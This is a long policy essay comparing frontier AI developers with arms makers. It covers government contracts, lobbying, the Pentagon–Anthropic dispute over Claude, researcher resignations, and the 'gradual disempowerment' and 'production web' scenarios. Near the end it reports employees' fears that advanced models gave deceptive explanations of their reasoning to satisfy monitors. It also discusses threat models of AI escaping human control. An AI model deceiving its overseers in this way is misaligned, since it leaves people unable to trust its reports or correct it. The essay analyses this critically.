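Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, and Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons, have large military contracts, while frontier AI developers have small ones. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic told investors that government agencies provide less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the company's total revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

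| | Revenue | Government business |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $71 billion in 2024 | 73% of revenue came from the US government |
| Anduril | About $2 billion in 2025, by press estimates | Nearly all its revenue; an Army agreement worth up to $20 billion over ten years |
| Palantir | $4.5 billion in 2025 | About 41% came from the US government; an Army agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years |
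| Anthropic | $33.2 billion in nine months of 2026 | Under 1% of revenue |

The Army agreements set spending ceilings, and the Army may spend much less. If it spent the full amounts evenly over the agreements' terms, Anduril would receive about as much each year as its total revenue in 2025, and Palantir would receive a little over a fifth of its 2025 revenue. By contrast, Anthropic took in $200 million about every 26 hours in the third quarter of 2026.

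Developers have nevertheless changed their rules to allow military work. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, lists several examples. OpenAI removed its ban on military use in January 2024. Meta offered its models for national security work that November, and in February 2025 Google dropped a ban on weapons work that it had adopted after employees protested in 2018. Google seems unlikely to have risked another dispute with its staff for a contract worth less than 0.1% of its annual revenue. The companies may believe in the work, or want the goodwill of a government that also makes decisions about power lines, chip exports and copyright.

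### Follow-on orders and rescues

The 2018 protests at Google were about Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract lapse, and Palantir became a main supplier. In 2024 the Pentagon signed a Maven contract with Palantir worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. The next contract tends to go to the same company because thousands of soldiers have learned to use its software and other systems depend on it, even though software has no production line to keep open. Anduril is building a large weapons factory in Ohio, which will need orders much as the aircraft plants Kurth described did.

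Frontier models are easier to replace. After the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026, it tested models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as substitutes for Anthropic's model, Claude (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). By September, officials expected to finish moving their classified work to other models within weeks (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). No air force could replace its bombers that quickly, so the follow-on imperative is weak for these companies, at least while several of them make models of similar quality.

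A bail-out is easier to imagine. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If sales disappointed, the company and its suppliers would have a strong reason to ask the government for help. AI Now argues that the race with China makes such companies look too strategically important to fail. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee loans for AI infrastructure. She withdrew the suggestion within hours, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bail-out for AI. But Congress rescued Lockheed by one vote in the Senate, so it is hard to know whether Sacks's assurance would hold in a crisis.

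### Jobs, officials and election money

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee over the previous year, which is about 150 employees for every billion dollars of revenue. Lockheed Martin has about 1,700 employees for every billion. Few districts therefore have voters who depend on a frontier developer for jobs. Data centres spread the money to more places, but they need many workers only during construction, and many towns have opposed them. Anduril is more like a traditional arms maker in this respect, since it has promised Ohio 4,000 jobs at its factory.

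People move between the industry and the government. AI Now points to Michael Kratsios, who went from the AI company Scale AI to run the White House science office, and to Jacob Helberg of Palantir, whom Trump chose for a senior economic post at the State Department. In 2025 the Army commissioned executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI as lieutenant colonels in its reserve. OpenAI had already put Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, on its board. As with retired officers at arms companies, it is difficult to tell whether these people are valued for their expertise or their influence. But engineers at frontier developers can choose among many private employers, so they are probably less anxious to please the Pentagon than a procurement officer nearing retirement is to please a contractor.

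Frontier developers spend less on lobbying than the largest arms makers. OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each, while Lockheed Martin usually spends more than $10 million a year. Meta spent more than $26 million in 2025, but it lobbies on many issues besides AI.

The larger sums have gone into elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes separate AI laws in each state, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation, and Meta was preparing to spend about $65 million on state elections. These figures are from early in the election year, so the final totals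 are probably higher.

Arms makers mostly lobby for orders. Most of this election money concerns rules, and some of it is on each side.

### China as an argument against regulation

A company is more likely to defeat a rule if it can argue that the rule would help China. According to AI Now, technology companies have made this argument since the mid-2010s, against a federal privacy law, a package of competition bills in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. In the newer version, which AI Now calls the "AI arms race 2.0", companies cite the rivalry with China to seek investment and subsidies as well as freedom from regulation. OpenAI, for example, has argued that national security requires a broad right to train models on copyrighted work.

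In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He quotes OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and Vice President Vance's warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He finds the same reasoning in China. Each government can then justify loosening its rules by pointing to the other, as Eisenhower's and Khrushchev's generals did to justify their missile programmes.

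Abiri thinks this reasoning depends on three wrong assumptions. One is that a faster country gains a lasting lead. He replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That is good evidence that leads are short-lived, but it will not persuade anyone who expects a sudden jump in capability.

Another assumption is that rules slow companies down a great deal. Abiri says that clear rules often help business, and credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. This may be true of rules on reporting or liability, but it can't be true of Amodei's proposed waiting period, whose purpose is to slow companies down. Anyone who supports pacing has to accept some loss of speed and argue that it is worth it.

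The last assumption, that a country is safer if it races without rules, is the weakest. If someone steals a model that helps people make biological weapons, the country where it was trained is in as much danger as its rival.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West's *Safety Co-option and Compromised National Security* (2025) is more concerned with military uses. Engineers of older dangerous technologies worked to agreed limits on risk. For example, an American nuclear reactor is supposed to have less than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious core damage each year. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have cited an arms race and speculative threats to human survival to justify replacing such limits with vaguer standards of their own. The armed forces may then adopt models that would fail the tests they apply to other equipment. This objection should appeal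 even to people who want to win the race, because an army that buys an unreliable system on the grounds that its rival might buy one makes itself weaker.

A good reply to these critics is that the rivalry with China is real, even if the sprint for superintelligence may not be, and that armed forces would take a serious risk by ignoring AI. The China argument also doesn't always favour the industry. It led the US government to restrict exports of advanced chips, and AI Now acknowledges that companies such as Nvidia lost a large market as a result. Nor does the argument always persuade Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to beat China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

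Some companies have also asked for rules. Anthropic backed California's law on frontier AI in 2025, and Amodei has since proposed a much stricter federal one. He has also argued that the United States should stay ahead because of the danger of authoritarian military power. These views are consistent if the rules bind every American developer and export controls hold China back, which is roughly what he proposes. The critics are right that the argument is convenient for the companies that use it, but whether a particular rule would help China depends on how much it slows developers and how close China is.

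### A brake that Congress doesn't have

American spending on new weapons fell by about two-thirds after the Cold War because one customer, the government, ordered less. The government could not slow frontier AI by buying less. If it halved its purchases, Lockheed Martin would lose more than a third of its revenue, while Anthropic would lose less than half of 1%. Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 in the past year, and no one can tell them all to stop buying. It also does not need Congress to pay for its next model, because it had raised $141.1 billion from investors by the end of June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026).

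This reverses the effect of political deadlock. Congress has to approve money for a weapon, usually every year, and if it does nothing the money eventually runs out. A frontier developer can carry on unless Congress passes a law to stop it or officials stop it under existing law.

Relying on private customers also removes some of the pressure to continue. No officer has built a career on Claude, and few members of Congress would have to answer to laid-off workers if it were cancelled. If customers found AI disappointing, investors could stop funding it without anyone's permission. But customers and investors respond mainly to whether a model is useful and profitable, so they could go on paying for a dangerous model that sells well.

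### The dispute over Claude

A company that earns little from the government can also refuse it more easily, as Anthropic did in 2026 when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allowed. According to Anthropic's court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

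| | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Pentagon starts using Claude under a special usage policy |
| September 2025 | It insists on "all lawful uses" |
| February 2026 | Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models |
| March 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws |
| August 2026 | A federal judge in California strikes down one designation |
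| September 2026 | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other by two votes to one |
| October 2026 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The government normally applies the supply chain risk label to companies tied to foreign adversaries. The label bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but not in other work. Before applying it to Anthropic, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude on his terms. The threat and the label are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is essential and the other that it is risky.

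In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI. The Washington court, interpreting a different law, held that the company's motives did not matter. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version after delivery. But the court thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

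Anthropic replies that this reasoning could apply to every government contractor. The objection is strong because nearly every software company trains or updates its product and sets some conditions on its use. On 18 November the government urged the full court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December.

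Neither side has softened. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out managing battles and developing weapons, much broader restrictions than the two in the company's petition. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon had used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. If so, the Pentagon depended on Claude more than its public position suggested, at least for a few months.

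### Who controls whom?

The Pentagon could not make Anthropic accept its terms. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the quarter when the Pentagon blacklisted it, and $17 billion two quarters later. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Anthropic has a reason to overstate the loss because it is trying to win a lawsuit, but even a loss of that size did not stop it from growing very quickly. Lockheed Martin could hardly refuse a comparable demand from a customer that provides 73% of its revenue.

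Anthropic could not control what the Pentagon did either. Within hours of the break in February, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply classified military networks. OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", though it said the contract kept limits similar to Anthropic's. Under the exit test, Anthropic could leave and was willing to accept the consequences, but leaving mostly changed which company supplied the models. Frazier wanted more competition among AI suppliers so that the government could choose models partly for their respect for civil liberties, but here competition helped the government replace a supplier that had insisted on a limit to protect civil liberties.

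In June the government showed much greater power over Anthropic as a regulator than it had as a customer. The Commerce Department put worldwide export restrictions on two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all its customers to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions, but they had taken two leading models off the market without a new law, which cancelling every government contract would not have done. A president who wanted to slow AI down would therefore have more power to do it than the small size of the contracts suggests. In its dispute over Claude, however, the Trump administration used its power to demand fewer restrictions on the model.

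## Could AI weaken the hold that members still have on their institutions?

Anthropic could turn down the Pentagon's terms because it didn't need the Pentagon's money. People inside a company or an army have a similar power when the institution needs their work. They can refuse an order, resign, sign a petition or tell outsiders what is happening. As AI systems learn to do these people's work, the institution may need them less.

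### What protest has achieved

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees, roughly one in twenty, signed a letter asking the company to leave the Pentagon's Project Maven. About a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out work on weapons. The employees had clearly won inside Google, but Maven continued without the company, and Google dropped its ban on weapons work in 2025.

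The people who resigned from AI companies in 2026 mostly objected to the direction of the whole industry. Several safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic in February (Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*), and later that month Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September had a much larger effect. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

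Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, so it is hard to accuse him of trying to profit. He said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He worried that pressure to move fast could make teams cut corners.

Evan Hubinger, who was still leading Anthropic's alignment research, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence (Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views, and some of his colleagues endorsed it under their own names.

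Amodei published his first essay on pacing a few days later. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) also credits Coxon with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill, though Congress had passed no new law by the end of November. It is hard to know how much of this he caused, because the Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed the companies and more than 1,000 employees had signed the Pacing the Frontier statement in July. Coxon accepted that his leaving would not slow the race on its own, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

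Employees who stayed have won smaller concessions that are easier to trace. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to work with state legislators on regulation, and the company then backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI says its policies depend mainly on what it sees in its own technology, and Curi adds that executives were also responding to a political backlash.

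These employees are powerful because they are scarce. In 2025 companies competing for the best researchers offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that pressure on AI companies has achieved a lot with modest effort, partly because the companies fear losing people they need.

But scarcity does not protect everyone. At the beginning of October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The three said OpenAI had punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they had repeatedly broken its rules on sensitive information, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question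 the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). The public evidence does not show who is right. Either way, colleagues may now hesitate to talk to an outside evaluator.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned the same week. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him calling such resignations "something of a cliché". If they become routine, each one will probably attract less attention.

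A resignation also removes one critic from the company, while the competition stays the same. The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* proposes a way for employees to limit that competition. Suppose OpenAI asks its researchers to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, because Anthropic might build one first. The researchers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to promise to strike if Anthropic tried to build one. Neither company would then need to fear that the other would get there first. Competition law is less strict about negotiations between unions than between companies, though the post concedes that this deal might be only borderline legal. The deal also wouldn't bind Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek.

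### Being needed

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), makes the general case that people could lose this kind of power everywhere. Its argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, for example by voting, and partly just by being needed. A government that depends on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content.
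3. If AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward results that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those results more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads. A company that no longer needs many workers can use its profits to influence the government that might have protected them.
6. If enough institutions drift away from what people want, people could permanently lose the ability to change them, and in the worst case to survive.

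Competition is enough to weaken members' hold on their institutions, even if nobody plans it and no AI system rebels. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than one that doesn't, and a state that keeps people in its defence ministry may fear falling behind one that replaces them with AI. People might even be richer for a while, since the economy could grow quickly as they lost control of it.

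The second step is the hardest to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has seen a modern society that could do without people. Their closest evidence comes from countries that depend on oil revenue, whose governments need less from their citizens and tend to listen to them less. However, Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Its government also kept taxing its citizens, so it still needed their money, and the case supports the argument about as much as it contradicts it. Norway suggests that a country with strong institutions can keep them after a windfall, at least while most people still have jobs.

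### Armies and arms makers

Armed forces are the best example of institutions that need people's consent. In late October 1918, with the war nearly lost, German admirals ordered the battle fleet to sea for a last fight with the British. Crews on several ships refused to go. The mutiny spread to the port of Kiel and then across Germany, and within two weeks the Kaiser had abdicated. The sailors had no say in Tirpitz's navy laws, but the admirals could not use a dreadnought without its crew of about a thousand men.

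An admiral would have had much less trouble if each of his ships had needed only ten technicians. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a dictator has to avoid antagonising the police and soldiers who keep him in power, because they can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. Automated forces would remove that risk, and automated surveillance would make it easier to stop a protest before it grew.

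AI models can also refuse orders, but the people who train them decide when. The Pentagon and Anthropic were partly arguing over who should control those refusals in Claude. Soldiers would lose the veto they used to have whichever side gets its way. The Pentagon wants the model to do whatever the law and its commanders allow, while Anthropic's position would give a veto to a few of its executives.

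The effect on an arms maker is more mixed. Its workers have seldom refused to make weapons, and the need to keep them employed has often brought more orders, as it did for Makarov's surplus missiles and the Abrams tanks. Politicians would have less reason to save a factory with 50 employees, so automation could make a weapon easier to cancel, a possibility Kulveit and colleagues do not consider. But the owners would still want the orders, and fewer people could notice and report that a weapon was faulty or overpriced.

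### The production web

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web", a group of automated companies that might escape everyone's control even if each one did roughly what its owners had asked.

The scenario begins with software that helps managers make decisions. Companies that let the software make more of the decisions grow faster, so their competitors copy them. Fast, automated companies find it easiest to trade with one another. A mining company sells iron to a steelmaker, the steelmaker supplies a robot maker, and the robot maker sells robots to the mining company. Their boards see excellent profits but can no longer follow what the companies are doing. Governments hesitate to interfere with businesses that are making the country rich, and struggle to write rules for activity they don't understand. Eventually the companies together use so much land, water or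 clean air that people cannot live.

Nobody in the story is clearly at fault. The mine fills legal orders, and if its owners closed it, another mine would take the business. Critch called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that has much the same outcome whichever people or machines carry it out. There was also no culprit when the committee of three officials built a missile most of them opposed, but the committee could have met again and cancelled it, whereas a production web has no committee to do that.

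Arms industries have come fairly close to this at times. In McNeill's account, nobody planned the British naval build-up as a whole. The important difference is that the build-up was slower. Parliament voted the money once a year and a ship took years to build, so people had time to object. The story of a loop of mines and robot factories is also vague about who the customers are. The loop has to pay its owners something, or they will eventually ask where the money is going.

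### Automating the people who might object

AI research could be one of the first kinds of work in which members lose their hold, because AI companies are trying to automate their own research. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its software. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised that work. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

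These figures come from the companies themselves, and no independent check of them is known. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Writing most of the code is also different from doing most of the research, since someone still has to decide what to build and whether the result is right. Of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, over half needed human intervention.

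Even so, the direction matters to anyone who hopes researchers will refuse to build something dangerous. Suppose a company has 1,000 trained researchers, can't hire more, and wants to build a model that many of them oppose. Suppose also that each person who works on it has a 1% chance of telling the public about a serious danger, whatever the others do.

| Researchers the project needs | Refusals needed to stop it | Chance that at least one of those working on it speaks out |
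|---|---|---|
| 500 | 501 | 99% |
| 50 | 951 | 39% |
| 5 | 996 | 5% |

If 700 of the 1,000 members object to a project, they can stop it when it needs 500 people, because only 300 others remain, but not when it needs 50. The danger is also much more likely to remain secret when fewer people work on it.

Before that happens, the remaining researchers may become more powerful. If 100 people share the work equally, losing one reduces output by about 1%. If AI takes over nine-tenths of the work and ten people do the part it can't do, losing one of them reduces output by about 10%. The best researchers may be in roughly this position now, which would help explain their pay. But a company can choose ten people for their loyalty much more easily than 500, and their power disappears when AI learns to do the last part. One writer guesses in Astral Codex Ten that researchers could start to become obsolete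 "as soon as next year". Even as a guess, this is a good reason for employees who want binding commitments to ask for them soon.

Researchers also notice problems. In November more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at OpenAI and Anthropic described fears about unreleased models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). One worry was that the most advanced models gave deceptive explanations of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. If such models did most of the safety research, executives would be relying on the models to report their own faults.

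The staff warnings had limited effect even while the companies still needed their employees. Wright (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* that both companies had continued training more powerful systems. Anthropic announced its delay six days later, and it is unclear how much its employees influenced that decision.

### Would a good adviser prevent this?

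Some AI safety researchers think the argument for gradual disempowerment fails if engineers can build AI that faithfully serves its users. People could ask such an AI where things are heading. If the answer was that they would lose control of the economy and starve, they would ask how to prevent it, and the AI could help them find others who wanted the same thing. Shareholders could tell their companies to stop, and a politician could win an election by promising to feed people before building more data centres.

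These critics think it much more likely that a few people would use obedient AI to take power from everyone else. The two risks may need different remedies, since laws on who may command automated police would help against a coup but might do little about a production web. For most people, losing power to a small group could still be almost as bad as losing it to a production web.

One reply is that a warning does not remove competition. Suppose an adviser tells a defence minister that automating the army would weaken democracy within twenty years, but that keeping soldiers would leave the country weaker than its rival within five. The minister may well automate the army, fully understanding the consequences. Good advice could help both countries hold back if they are in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would also need a way to catch and penalise cheating. AI might help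 inspectors catch it.

Another reply is that people want things that conflict. Most want cheap goods and convenient services this year, and also want their grandchildren to have some control over their own lives. An adviser can faithfully help people get the first while they slowly lose the second. An adviser that overruled them for their own good would prevent that loss, but then the adviser would be in charge.

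The critics seem right about the extreme version, because Kulveit and colleagues do not explain convincingly how people who still own the companies and command the armies would all lose control together. But the milder version, in which fewer and fewer people can refuse or object, needs much weaker assumptions. Good advisers would not obviously prevent it, since a general with a loyal adviser and automated troops doesn't need soldiers to agree with him.

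### How much control did membership ever give?

Critics also object that institutions treated people badly long before AI. States that depended completely on human labour kept slaves and serfs, and in the First World War Britain called up men who were not allowed to vote. The usual reply is that there was a limit, because an institution that treated its people badly enough eventually lost their work or obedience. Britain gave almost all men the vote in 1918, partly because it needed men as soldiers and it was hard to deny soldiers the vote. By then the war had killed hundreds of thousands of them.

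People staffed every part of the arms industries, but most of them had very little control over what the industries built. The Manhattan Project needed its physicists more than almost any institution has needed its staff, yet only one left Los Alamos when the German threat disappeared, and Szilard's petition did not reach Truman in time. Each physicist could have stopped working, but to have any effect he would have had to act with many others, against the wishes of colleagues who wanted to finish. The Kiel sailors, by contrast, already knew one another's views and faced death if they obeyed. In the American and Soviet cases, members used their bargaining power mainly to keep production going.

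Most of the people who reduced a build-up had formal authority. Katō overruled his admirals, Nixon closed the germ weapons programme, and Congress bound itself to close bases. This is a reason to worry less about AI replacing workers in an arms factory and more about its effect on elections, legislatures and the chain of command.

AI could even increase leaders' control. Eisenhower did not impose a smaller target list on Air Force planners who believed in a large one and had built their careers on it. An automated planning staff would have no careers to protect and might have written him a shorter list the same day. But it would also have written a longer list for a president who wanted one, and no science adviser would have come back from the planners to tell him that it was overkill. This also assumes that the system would have done as he asked, and by Hubinger's account Anthropic does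 not yet have a plan for ensuring that a superintelligence would.
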